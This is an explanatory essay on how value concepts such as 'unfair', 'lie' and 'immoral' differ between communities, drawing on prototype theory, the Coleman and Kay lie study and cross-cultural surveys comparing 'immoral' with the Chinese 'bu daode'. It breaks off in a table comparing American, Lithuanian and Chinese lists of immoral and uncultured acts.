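# Translating Value Concepts Between Communities That Define Them Differently

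## What does it mean for two communities not to share a value concept?

A value concept is a concept, such as harm, fairness, honour or immorality, that people use to evaluate acts, people or arrangements. Dictionaries usually pair the words for these concepts across languages, but the pairings can mislead because speakers of the two languages do not always apply the paired words to the same acts. Philosophers, anthropologists, linguists and psychologists have studied such mismatches, and they disagree about how deep the mismatches go and whether better pairings could repair them.

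Much work already relies on the pairings. Psychologists compare countries using translated questionnaires about values, scholars of comparative ethics describe one tradition's virtues in another's vocabulary, courts apply human rights law in many languages, and developers expect a single AI model to handle moral language in all of them. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, describes equality and non-discrimination as widely accepted foundations of human rights law, but warns that "fairness" has proved notoriously hard to translate.

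A community here is any group of people whose use of a value word a researcher studies together. It need not coincide with a language or a country. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how language technology deals with culture, points out that English speakers have no single set of norms, while the Nordic countries share a fairly uniform culture across several languages.

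### Words, concepts and extensions

A concept is what a word expresses, and words from different languages can express the same concept, as "dog" and the French "chien" do. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three answers: a representation in the mind, an ability (such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them), or an abstract meaning that exists whether or not anybody grasps it. The problem of translation arises on all three views, but it is easiest to state in terms of abilities. Two communities share a concept to the extent that their members sort cases and reason about them in the same way.

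The extension of a word is everything the word applies to. The extension of "cruel" includes every cruel act, even those nobody has described yet. A definition is a rule that fixes an extension. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains the strict sense, in which a definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, "bachelor" is defined as an unmarried man. If value concepts had definitions of this kind, a translator could find the differences between two concepts by comparing their lists of conditions. But philosophers have produced very few definitions that other philosophers accept. They long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and none of the many replacements has won general agreement. One response is prototype theory, which organises a concept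 around typical features that its members need not all have.

When definitions are lacking, comparing what two communities apply their words to cannot establish that they share a concept, because words with different meanings can have the same extension (the set of things they apply to). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of equilateral and equiangular triangles, which are the same triangles under two descriptions that differ in meaning. The same could happen with value words. Suppose the acts one village calls "forbidden by the elders" are exactly the acts its neighbours call "cruel". The two lists would match until the elders forbade something harmless. Conversely, two people can mean the same thing by a word but disagree about its extension, as the philosopher David Chalmers observes in *Verbal Disputes* about people who disagree over whether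 O.J. Simpson is a murderer.

A researcher also cannot assume that members of one community all share a concept. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge similarities among animals or among politicians, with questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each participant answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so the judgments were stable. Yet two random participants agreed only about half the time. From the way the answers clustered, the researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. Participants did not notice this variation, and across most levels of actual agreement they expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them.

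The estimate does not carry over to "harm" or "fair", because animals and politicians are not value concepts and because judgments of similarity depend on the respect in which people compare things. But the result does count against requiring identical judgments for a concept to be shared, since many neighbours would then not share the concept of a penguin. A more useful standard is that two communities fail to share a value concept when the differences between them are larger, or more systematic, than the differences among the members of each.

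### Thin and thick value words

Philosophers call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin words because they evaluate an act but barely describe it. "Cruel", "kind", "selfish" and "honourable" are thick words, which do both. For example, a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent gave their own interests a certain priority over other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams, who argued in 1985 that thick concepts are both world-guided and action-guiding. The facts determine whether the concept applies, and when it does, someone often has a reason to act. A comparison of extensions leaves out a value word's action-guiding role, which is what the word does in praise, blame, advice and decision.

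Thick words give the clearest examples of concepts that one community has and another may lack. Two societies can understand courage so differently that they have two concepts of it. "Chaste" belongs to a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble" to a culture of honour. Kyle explains in *Justice, thick versus thin* that whether justice is thick or thin depends on what thick and thin concepts are, which philosophers hotly debate. People also disagree about what counts as "harm", though the word can look purely descriptive. Physical injury is the standard example, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records disputes over hurt feelings and over acts that seem to damage nobody, such as eating disapproved food or privately thinking ill of someone.

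People may also understand a thick word but decline to use it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual display may refuse to call it "lewd" while knowing which acts other people call lewd. A researcher who counted only how often people used the word would wrongly conclude that they lacked the concept when they had rejected it.

The philosopher John McDowell thought that outsiders cannot anticipate how insiders will use a thick concept without understanding what insiders see in the acts they praise or condemn, though outsiders need not agree with them. He therefore rejected the view that a thick concept is a neutral description with an attitude attached. If it were, he reasoned, an outsider could learn the description alone and then group together exactly the acts that insiders do. His premise can be at least partly tested by having an outsider study a list of old cases and then checking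 whether they can predict the insiders' verdicts on new ones.

### Two villages and a queue

Easton and Weston are two invented villages with different languages. Each language has a word that the dictionary translates as "unfair". Five people are waiting at a baker's stall in the market between the villages when a man walks to the front and buys a loaf. People from Easton condemn what he did, but people from Weston do not.

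They may disagree about the facts. Perhaps the Weston people have heard that the man has a sick child at home, while the Easton people think he dislikes waiting. In that case, the quarrel ends once everyone has the same information. Many real moral disputes have this cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), which gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects.

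Two communities with the same values could reach different verdicts on cutting in line if they disagreed about any one of the facts involved. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 407 people when somebody may cut in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Participants also estimated how long the person would delay the line, how much that person would gain, how much the others would lose, and what would happen if everyone were free to do the same. The paper's examples show why these details matter. A customer can probably skip the line to replace a dropped spoon but probably not to get a soda. Asking for a glass of tap water is usually acceptable, though it might delay the line as long as the soda would.

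The two communities may instead disagree about how much weight a value carries. Everyone knows about the child and accepts that the man treated the people in the queue unfairly, in the same sense of the word. People in Easton think this settles the matter, while people in Weston think the child's need counts for more. More information or clearer definitions will not resolve this disagreement. Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest in the 1950s, reported differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he thought differences in factual belief could not explain. Critics have challenged his reading. Even if he was right, it would still be unclear whether the two groups weighed a common value differently or applied different concepts.

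The remaining possibility at the baker's stall is that the two villages' words mean different things. Both villages know about the child and care about him equally. But Easton's word covers breaking the order of arrival, while Weston's covers treating people worse than their need or standing entitles them to be treated, so only Easton's word applies to what the man did. An interpreter who translates both words as "unfair" makes the villagers seem to contradict each other when they don't.

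Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Two people may agree that Sue said something false, that she believed it, and that she deserves no blame, and still argue over whether she "lied", because one of them counts any false statement as a lie. He suggests banning the word and seeing whether they still disagree. Without "unfair", the villagers can still say that the man went ahead of earlier arrivals and that his need was greater than theirs. If they agree on this and on whether anyone should reproach him, they were arguing about a word. If they still disagree about the reproach, their dispute is about more than the word. Chalmers adds that questions about words can have serious consequences, since whether a community counts an act as "torture" may change its whole attitude to the act. Words matter in the market too, where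 a person who has waited an hour may have no short way to complain if Weston has no word for ignoring the order of arrival.

The answers to a survey that asks only "Was this unfair?" don't distinguish between these situations. Suppose that 80 per cent of Easton and 20 per cent of Weston answer yes. The two communities could differ in their beliefs about the man, in their concepts of unfairness or, if respondents heard the question as asking whether he did wrong, in the weight they give to fairness. Surveys that ask people to rank values run the same risk. In the Rokeach Value Survey, a standard psychological instrument, respondents rank a list of value terms by personal importance, and the result measures weight only if everybody is ranking the same things. The psychologist Edward Ragsdale, in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, describes asking respondents to explain the values they had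 ranked. One person who ranked "equality" first meant something very different by it from another who ranked it last, and meaning tended to shift with rank. Ragsdale criticises Shalom Schwartz's large cross-cultural studies, which use a modified version of the survey, for still assuming that the terms mean the same to everyone.

The opposite mistake is to see a clash of values where circumstances have changed. Ragsdale takes his argument from the psychologist Karl Duncker, who discussed usury in 1939. People in Biblical times condemned interest on loans, and people today accept it. But borrowers then were mostly in desperate need, whereas under capitalism a loan often finances a profitable business, and the lender can reasonably claim a share of the profit. Duncker concluded that money-lending had two meanings, each with its own valuation. He also suggested that differences in valuation may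 always reflect differences in meaning, which would leave no pure disagreements about weight. Researchers can't test that suggestion if they infer the meaning from the valuation. They need separate evidence of what people take an act to be, independent of whether they approve of it.

### Degrees in place of definitions

The proposal examined here has two steps. The first is to give each of many cases a membership score from 0 to 1 for how far it falls under a concept, instead of searching for a definition. The second is to use these scores to link one community's concepts to another's. The invented scores below illustrate this for the two words that the dictionary translates as "unfair".

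| Case | Easton's word | Weston's word |
|---|---|---|
| A young man passes the queue to save time | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A father with a sick child passes the queue | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The baker serves an old woman before earlier arrivals | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| An old woman waits her turn behind children | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A definition of Easton's word as "departing from the order of arrival" would treat the first three cases alike. The scores record the villagers' hesitation about the father. They also show an interpreter where the dictionary is safe to use (the young man) and where it will cause trouble (the old woman). A community's framework consists of its value concepts and the relations among them. A mapping is a set of links from one framework to another. Each link, or correspondence, has a relation (same, broader, narrower or overlapping) and a degree of confidence. In this example the relation is "overlapping".

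A successful mapping should predict how people in Weston will apply their word to cases that were not used to build it, and do so better than the dictionary does. It should distinguish disagreements about facts, weight and concepts, so case descriptions must specify the relevant facts, and researchers must ask separately whether a word applies and whether the act was wrong. It must also allow the answer "no counterpart", because a method that found a counterpart for every concept would be inventing some of them. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a collection of concepts from non-Western cultures in which about a quarter had no match in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings.

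The proposal fails if the scores vary as much within each village as between the two, or if the links fit the old cases but not the new ones. It also fails if the scores match but one village's word expresses a serious accusation and the other's a mild complaint. Some philosophers would expect it to fail for certain pairs of frameworks, which they regard as incommensurable, meaning that no common terms could state both. A more practical danger is that the two villages may interpret the descriptions of the cases differently. If "waiting her turn" means one thing in Easton and another in Weston, the villagers are scoring different cases.

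## Do value concepts have better and worse examples?

A score of 0.7 for how far an act falls under "unfair" makes sense only if some acts are clearer cases of unfairness than others. The first evidence that concepts work this way came from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's studies of ordinary nouns such as "bird" and "furniture" in the 1970s. Linguists and psychologists have since looked for the same pattern in value words such as "lie" and "immoral". People seem to find some lies and wrongs better examples than others. It is less clear that a poor example belongs to the concept to a lesser degree.

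### Rosch's experiments

Rosch called the classical view of concepts as definitions Aristotelian, and she opposed its assumption that all members of a category belong to it equally. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, vehicles and weapons. The scale ran from 1, for a very good example of the category, to 7, for a very poor example or an item that did not belong. Her instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which you would rather own.

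The average ratings were very stable. When Rosch split the students into two random halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or more (1 would be a perfect match) in every category. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the top-rated item a rating of 1. But averaging over a hundred people cancels out many of their differences, so the averages can correlate highly even when individuals disagree a good deal. Rosch's figures are therefore compatible with those of Marti and colleagues, whose participants often disagreed about which animals are alike.

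Typicality also predicted what people did in other tasks. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch reports that people are quicker to confirm that typical members belong to a category. Children learn the typical members first, and adults tend to start with them when they list a category's members. Typicality also affects everyday speech. An English speaker can say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it would be odd to say this of a robin, because a robin is a typical bird.

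Rosch and Mervis found that the more typical members of a category share more attributes with its other members and fewer with neighbouring categories. The same pattern appeared in artificial categories, so it does not depend on what people already know about birds or fruit.

Rosch warned that these findings do not settle how the mind stores a category. People might compare a new item with an abstract summary or with particular examples they remember, and give similar ratings either way. Her 1975 ratings also cover only things that a picture can show unambiguously. She left out "relative" and "number" for this reason, and would have had to leave out "injustice" too.

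Value words therefore need evidence of their own. Sun, Kinsella and Igou (2024), in *A Guide to Prototype Analyses in Cross-Cultural Research*, give two conditions for a concept to have a prototype structure. People must be able to name its features and reliably rate how central each one is, and the central features must affect how people think about the concept. Psychologists have used this method to study forgiveness, heroism and honour. However, participants in these studies rate features, such as bravery in a hero, and a list of central features does not show how far a particular act counts as heroic.

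### Eight stories about lying

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested how people apply the value word "lie" to whole cases. They proposed that in a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They then wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these three elements being present or absent. They gave the stories to 71 native speakers of American English at a Californian university and kept the responses of 67. Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, reproduces the stories and the average scores.

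| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe has eaten a cake and denies it | yes | yes | yes | 6.96 |
| Katerina says she is sick to avoid a test, and turns out to be sick | no | yes | yes | 5.16 |
| A guest praises a dismal party, not expecting his hostess to believe him | yes | yes | no | 4.70 |
| A fan calls in sick on the day of a game, and turns out to have food poisoning | no | yes | no | 4.61 |
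| A boy on his way to play pool says he is "going by the candy store", which has moved | yes | no | yes | 3.66 |
| Mary hides a date with her ex-boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he has been ill | no | no | yes | 3.48 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | yes | no | no | 2.97 |
| A golfer says truthfully who stepped on a ball | no | no | no | 1.06 |

A definition that required all three elements would count only Moe's denial as a lie. If the definition required only that the speaker believe the statement to be false, the first four stories would count equally as lies, although respondents scored them differently. Among the eight stories there are nineteen pairs in which one story has every element of the other and at least one more. The Japanese blog hellog, in *Prototype Semantics of "Lie"* (2016), quotes Coleman and Kay's conclusion that most respondents gave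 the higher score to the story with more elements in all nineteen pairs. The difference was statistically significant at the 0.01 level in eighteen of them. The speaker's belief mattered most, the intent to deceive came second, and actual falsity mattered least.

Coleman and Kay asked respondents to choose between "a lie", "not a lie" and "I can't say", and then to say how sure they were that most others would agree. They did not ask how much of a lie a statement was. Someone who chose "a lie" and was very sure of agreement scored 7, and someone who could not say scored 4. An average of 4.6 could therefore come from respondents who were unsure or from confident respondents who disagreed with each other.

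Each combination of elements was also tested with only one story, and some of the stories can be read in more than one way. Coleman and Kay classed the fan who calls in sick as having no intent to deceive, presumably because his boss has already warned him that he will need a better excuse. Many readers will think he was trying to deceive the boss anyway. When Adha put a version of the story to Hungarians, one said that the man's intention had led him to lie. If some of the Californians read it the same way, the score for false belief alone is too high.

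People's judgments about whether someone lied also depend on the answer choices they are given. In 2015, Turri and Turri told participants about Jacob, who wants to protect his friend Mary from federal agents. He thinks she is at her brother's house and tells the agents she is at the grocery store, which is where she actually is. Participants could answer that Jacob actually lied or that he only thought he lied, and 10 per cent said that he lied. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann argued that this result was due to the wording. When they used their own versions of the two answers, 81 per cent said that he lied. The figure was 58 per cent when they drew attention to the truth of what he said. A score for "lie" needs to be reported with the exact question used to obtain it.

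The three elements may not be fundamental either. Sweetser (2012), in *The Definition of Lie*, argues that the word's meaning depends on a culture's models of how people exchange information. In the dismal party example, whether the guest's thanks count as a lie depends partly on whether people treat such remarks as information at all.

### Harm as the typical wrong

In 2012, Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz made the broader claim that people make all moral judgments by comparing acts with a mental template in which someone intentionally makes someone else suffer. The theory is called dyadic morality, after the pair of agent and victim. Chelsea Schein and Gray, who developed it further, treat harm as something people perceive in degrees. The closer an act seems to the template, the more immoral it should seem, so punching a stranger should be a better example of immorality than insulting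 a flag.

Gray, Young and Waytz also call the template "a core feature of all immoral acts", in a passage quoted in *Are There Different Moral Domains?* (2016) by Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa. Few would object if the claim covered only typical wrongs. Applied to all immoral acts, it comes close to stating a necessary condition, which prototype theory was meant to avoid.

Jonathan Haidt and other pluralists reject the idea that all moral judgment rests on a template of harm to a victim. They distinguish at least five kinds of moral concern (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and argue that most societies care about all five. On their view, people can condemn the desecration of a temple without thinking that anyone suffers from it. Gray and his colleagues reply that the template leads people to perceive a victim even where there objectively is none. To test that reply, researchers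 have to ask people whether an act has a victim separately from whether it is wrong.

Berniūnas and colleagues surveyed 266 university students in Mongolia. Each student read two stories and said whether the act was wrong and whether it hurt or was unfair to anyone. Those who condemned an act also said whether it would still be wrong if a respected authority approved of it, or in a country where everyone accepted it. The students treated acts of all five kinds as moral wrongs in this sense, which supports the pluralists, though only about half condemned the acts in one of the loyalty stories and one of the authority stories. About three quarters condemned the acts in the two sanctity stories. All 51 students who read about cheating condemned it, compared with 41 of the 43 who read about hitting, so hitting was not the most widely condemned act. Because the answers were yes or no, they don't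 show whether students who condemned a breach of sanctity thought it less wrong than hitting.

The researchers concluded that harm may count as a moral wrong only when it is unjust. In their example, a dentist does nothing wrong by causing pain to fix a tooth, but does wrong by causing the same pain to take a gold one. If they are right, an act's score for "harm" cannot substitute for its score for "immoral". If "immoral" has several kinds of good example, as the pluralist objection holds, a researcher who scores every act by how closely it resembles a punch will underrate the wrongs that a community sees in disrespect or defilement.

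### Better and worse odd numbers

Typicality ratings alone don't establish graded membership, because people also give them for concepts that aren't graded. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated Rosch's rating task with concepts that have exact definitions, such as "odd number". Participants rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. The number 7 may seem a better example than 1,003, but both are equally odd. Similarly, a person might call hitting a better example of harm than insulting and still think that both are harm without qualification.

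In *Concepts as Prototypes*, the psychologist James Hampton accepts that typicality ratings alone prove little. He suggests that when people have to rank examples, they use whatever dimension lets them do so, which for numbers may be familiarity or simplicity. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more similar to other names. Hampton thinks better evidence comes from what typicality predicts, above all how people decide what belongs to a category.

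McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, had one group of Princeton students decide whether items belonged to various categories and another rate how typical the items were. The first group disagreed considerably about the atypical items, and when they repeated the task some weeks later, they changed their minds about them up to a quarter of the time. Hampton later found that typicality ratings predicted how likely people were to include most borderline items in a category. People should agree more about which numbers are odd, and change their minds less, because anyone who knows the rule can check a number like 1,003.

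Researchers could run the same test on value words. If "unfair" is a graded concept, people should disagree with one another about its poor examples, and some should change their own answers when asked again. Coleman and Kay's middling scores fit this prediction, but a single questionnaire cannot show whether people would change their minds about the nurse or the polite guest.

Hampton's studies of vagueness suggest that such a test would give inconsistent answers. He and a student, Bayo Aina, let participants say that an item was definitely in a category, possibly in it or definitely not in it, and asked them again a week later. Only 73 per cent of the answers stayed the same, compared with 83 per cent in a group that could say only yes or no. The extra option should have made the answers more consistent if there were a stable zone of doubtful cases. More than 5 per cent of the answers changed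 from definitely in to definitely out, or the reverse.

Hampton also asked people why they had put items in between. The most common reason, at 31 per cent, was that the answer depends on whether you take the category broadly or narrowly. Another 25 per cent of the reasons were that people didn't know enough about the item. With a value word, these two problems would need different remedies. A villager who can't decide whether the man at the baker's stall acted unfairly may need to hear more about the sick child, or may know everything relevant and find that "unfairly" has a strict and a loose sense.

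The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have precise boundaries that nobody fully knows. On his account, a score of 0.7 would reflect speakers' ignorance rather than a partial degree of membership. Hampton replies that people often give reasons other than ignorance for hesitating, but this is weak evidence against Williamson because his theory does not require speakers to believe it. The dispute matters less for translation, since scores that predict how people in Weston will use their word are useful to an interpreter whether or not the word has a hidden boundary.

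### The striped apple

People often combine value words with other words, as in "cruel punishment" or "unfair but harmless". Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, has a simple rule for calculating a combination's score from the scores for its parts. Under this rule, the degree to which something belongs to both of two categories is the lower of its degrees of membership in each.

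Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith showed in 1981 that this rule gives the wrong answers for typicality. A striped apple might score 0.4 as an apple and 0.8 as a striped thing. The rule then scores it 0.4 as a striped apple, even though it may be a perfect example of one. The rule also mishandles contradictions. Something that scores 0.5 as an apple also scores 0.5 as a non-apple, so the rule scores it 0.5 as "an apple that is not an apple", when nothing should score above 0.

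Hampton replies that people do not follow the rules of logic here either. In his studies, people said that chess is not a sport, yet agreed that it is a sport which is also a game. They said that a tent is not a dwelling, yet called it a dwelling that is not a building. When shown pictures of faces, they accepted a less happy face as a "happy child" if it looked very childlike. He concludes that people merge the typical features of two concepts into a new prototype instead of finding what the two categories have in common. On this reading, Osherson and Smith refuted a method of calculation but did not refute prototypes.

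Jerry Fodor drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts. In Hampton's paraphrase, Fodor argues that a complex thought gets its meaning entirely from its parts and how they fit together. Prototypes do not combine that way, so he concludes that concepts must be something else, although people may have prototypes as well. Hampton agrees that prototypes are badly suited to logic. He thinks people reason logically only when they hold a word's meaning fixed, and he borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who asked whether the question "Are we still Christians?" makes sense if "Christian" has no sharp boundary. One can stipulate that Christians are the people baptised in certain churches and count them, or argue about what Christianity really demands and how far "we" live up to it.

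Some uses of value words have a stipulated meaning, as when a law defines cruel treatment, and others are open to argument, as when neighbours disagree about what cruelty really is. Membership scores, which rate how well something fits a concept, suit the second kind of use better. But an interpreter who knows a village's scores for "cruel" and for "punishment" still can't work out its score for "cruel punishment" and will have to ask.

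### From good examples to membership scores

Among the value words discussed here, "lie" has the strongest evidence of better and worse examples. Coleman and Kay's results justify ranking cases of lying from clearer to less clear, at least for American students in about 1980, but they don't justify assigning exact degrees. Rescaling the sick fan's 4.61 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 would not mean that his excuse was six tenths of a lie. For "immoral", the Mongolian answers show which acts people condemn, but not how good an example of immorality each act is.

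Ratings of examples are also harder to interpret for value words than for birds, because a high rating may reflect admiration for the example more than how clearly it belongs to the category. Hampton cites findings by Medin and Atran that, outside student samples, people tend to judge examples more by how well they serve a goal or meet an ideal than by how closely they resemble other members. The best example of an honourable act may then be one that hardly anybody has ever performed. Rosch could tell her students to ignore which dogs they liked, but it is much harder to ignore one's admiration when rating heroes.

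Researchers who want membership scores should therefore ask separately whether the word applies and how good an example the act is. They should repeat the questions a few weeks later and publish the spread of answers along with the average. The father who passes the queue with a sick child at home scored 0.7 for Easton's word. That score could come from seven villagers in ten firmly calling what he did unfair and three firmly denying it, in which case an interpreter who uses the word will start an argument. It could also come from all ten hesitating, in which case the interpreter would do better to describe what the father did without using the word.

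## How much do the typical examples differ between cultures?

Researchers have compared the typical examples of a few value words across languages. The best-documented difference is between the English "immoral" and its standard Chinese translation, "bu daode". Dictionaries pair the two words, and bilingual speakers accept the pairing, but students in Beijing are more likely to apply "bu daode" to spitting in the street than to killing.

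### Two words that bilinguals match

Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, compared the English word "immoral" with the Chinese "bu daode" in three studies. Any difference they found might have come from a bad translation, so they first checked the translation with 47 bilingual Chinese students at a university in Hong Kong. They asked 16 students to translate "immoral" into Chinese, and 15 wrote "bu daode" while one wrote a variation of it. The other 31 students were given a choice between "bu daode" and another dictionary translation, which can also mean "evil", and all of them chose "bu daode".

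The students agreed almost completely, but they were matching words with words, and nobody asked them which acts they would apply each word to. The forced choice also offered only one alternative.

In the first study, about 600 university students in five cities completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese. The researchers sorted the 1,259 usable examples into 46 categories. Students in Vancouver and Melbourne most often mentioned stealing and harming others. In Shanghai, the most common examples were littering and spitting, and in Beijing, they included neglecting one's duty to one's parents, breaking public rules and betraying people. Killing made up 8 per cent of examples in Vancouver and 4 per cent in Melbourne, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Stealing and lying were among the most frequent categories in all five cities.

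The frequencies in Vancouver and Melbourne correlated at 0.89. None of the correlations between these two cities and Beijing or Shanghai exceeded 0.26, and none was reliably different from zero. Students in Hong Kong answered the same Chinese question as students on the mainland, but their examples correlated more strongly with Melbourne's (0.58) and Vancouver's (0.40) than with Beijing's (0.22) and Shanghai's (0.15). Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixture of Chinese and Western moral education. A single mapping from "Chinese" to "English" would misdescribe one of these two Chinese-speaking communities.

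### Spitting and killing

People list what comes to mind first, so a student who doesn't list killing may still think the word applies to it. The second study therefore gave everyone the same 26 acts, drawn from the lists. Students could label each act "Immoral", "Wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "Not wrong at all". The table gives the percentage who chose "Immoral" (or "bu daode") for some of the acts. The Western column combines Canadian and Australian students, whose answers hardly differed.

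| Act | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16 | 35 | 75 |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Having casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Reading someone's diary without permission | 63 | 81 | 83 |
| Taking advantage of someone to better oneself | 68 | 67 | 63 |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
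| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |

The Western and Beijing students differed significantly on 15 of the 26 acts. For the other 11, such as adultery and taking advantage of people, an interpreter could use the dictionary translation without much risk.

In Beijing, 42 per cent of the students called killing immoral, and all the others chose "Wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these other students saw killing as a matter for the law, or as too extreme for a word about morality. In the Confucian tradition, which has shaped Chinese moral education for more than two thousand years, people show good character in small daily acts of courtesy, and criminal law is for those whose behaviour goes far beyond incivility. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask the students for their reasons.

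The wording of the middle option also makes the figure hard to interpret. An English speaker asked whether a massacre was "unkind" might well answer that it was wrong but that "unkind" wasn't the best word, without denying that it was unkind. In the same way, some Beijing students may have thought that killing is "bu daode" but deserves a stronger word. The option combines whether a word applies with whether it is the right word to use, and a membership score should measure only the first.

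### Harmful or uncivilised?

In the third study, 128 American adults and 315 people in mainland China labelled the same 26 acts and rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was on six-point scales. The researchers compared the acts each person called immoral with those the same person called wrong but not immoral. For Americans, the immoral acts scored 1.65 points higher on harm and 0.69 points higher on incivility. For the Chinese participants, they scored 0.36 points higher on harm and 0.84 higher on incivility. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80 between their average ratings, but agreed much less about which acts were immoral, with a correlation of 0.24.

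Buchtel and colleagues conclude that Westerners link immorality mainly to harm, and mainland Chinese mainly to incivility. If "bu daode" expresses a moral judgment, the finding is evidence against the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people judge every wrong by how closely it resembles a template of harm.

However, "uncivilised" is a translated word too, and its English and Chinese versions match no better than "immoral" and "bu daode" do. American and Chinese ratings of incivility correlated at only 0.14. Americans tended to rate harmful acts as uncivilised (a correlation of 0.80), while Chinese ratings of harm and incivility were almost unrelated (0.15). An English speaker who learns that "bu daode" means something like "uncivilised" may therefore think of brutality when a Chinese speaker has littering in mind.

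### Taking the word away

In *Beyond the Moral Domain*, Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) used a method close to Chalmers's test of banning the disputed word. They surveyed 566 people, mostly students, at a university in Shenyang, China, and left "daode" out of the questions. Each participant read three stories of one kind and, like the Mongolian students described earlier, said whether each act was wrong and whether it would still be wrong if respected people or a whole country accepted it.

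The share who answered yes each time was 95 per cent for chuckling at a disabled person, 91 per cent for killing a squirrel, 87 per cent for spitting, 67 per cent for cursing and 58 per cent for hitting someone with a ruler. None of the stories involved killing a person, but students who condemn killing a squirrel so firmly are unlikely to think murder acceptable. This supports the view that the low figure for killing in Beijing reflected the word's meaning.

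Americans and Chinese seem to disagree about how serious it is to spit in the street, as well as about what to call it. *Moralization East and West* (2022), a later paper by the Vilnius researchers, compared Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants using similar questions. The Chinese were slightly more inclined to treat harm, unfairness and similar offences as wrong everywhere and regardless of authority, but only they strongly condemned uncultured behaviour such as spitting in this way. If the communities had put different labels on the same judgments, this difference should have disappeared once the label was removed.

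A newer study, *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the disagreement may be smaller than the percentages from Beijing imply. Its 398 participants, recruited from the general population of the United Kingdom, Spain and China, imagined seeing somebody damage street furniture, drop litter or jump a queue. People in all three countries found these acts about equally uncivil. On a scale from 1 (not at all immoral) to 7 (extremely immoral), the Chinese participants rated the person responsible 5.96 on average, the Spanish 5.63 and the British 5.56.

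The British participants' average rating of the litterer's immorality was 5.56 out of 7, which fits poorly with Chen-Xia and colleagues' statement that people from the highly collectivistic culture considered the offenders immoral and people from individualistic cultures did not. In earlier research, which offered three labels, only 20 per cent of Western students called littering immoral, compared with 67 per cent of students in Beijing. The British ratings may suggest stronger condemnation partly because participants were judging a person instead of an act. They also could not answer "wrong, but not immoral", so anyone who disapproved of the litterer may have used the immorality scale to express it. For a translator, the labels are better evidence of whether an English speaker would actually say "immoral", and the scale is better evidence of whether the speaker would object to the word.

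### What Americans, Chinese and Lithuanians list

Free-listing is a standard method in cognitive anthropology, the study of how members of a culture organise what they know. Researchers ask people to write down every example of a category they can think of, then count how many people mention each item and how early. The examples come from the participants, whereas a questionnaire written in the United States may leave out the acts that matter most in China.

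*Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* (Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, 2018) used free-listing to test whether each language separates immoral acts from merely uncultured ones. In each country, one group listed at least five immoral acts and another listed at least five uncultured acts. Each group had 49 to 65 members. The Chinese word for "uncultured" was "bu wenming", which can also mean "uncivilised".

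Of the 60 Americans who listed immoral acts, 82 per cent mentioned killing and 78 per cent mentioned stealing. Cheating, rape and lying came next. The most common items on the 57 Chinese lists were being loud in public (49 per cent), littering (47 per cent), spitting (42 per cent) and cutting in line (26 per cent). Only one Chinese participant mentioned killing. The Lithuanians' lists began with lying, stealing and killing.

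The American lists of uncultured and immoral acts were quite different, with only stealing in the top ten of both. The lists of uncultured acts began with swearing, farting and nose-picking. The Lithuanian top tens had three acts in common, and the Chinese top tens had seven, including the same three acts at the top of each.

| Overlap between "immoral" and "uncultured" | USA | Lithuania | China |
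|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in both top tens | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Acts in both top twenties | 2 | 5 | 12 |

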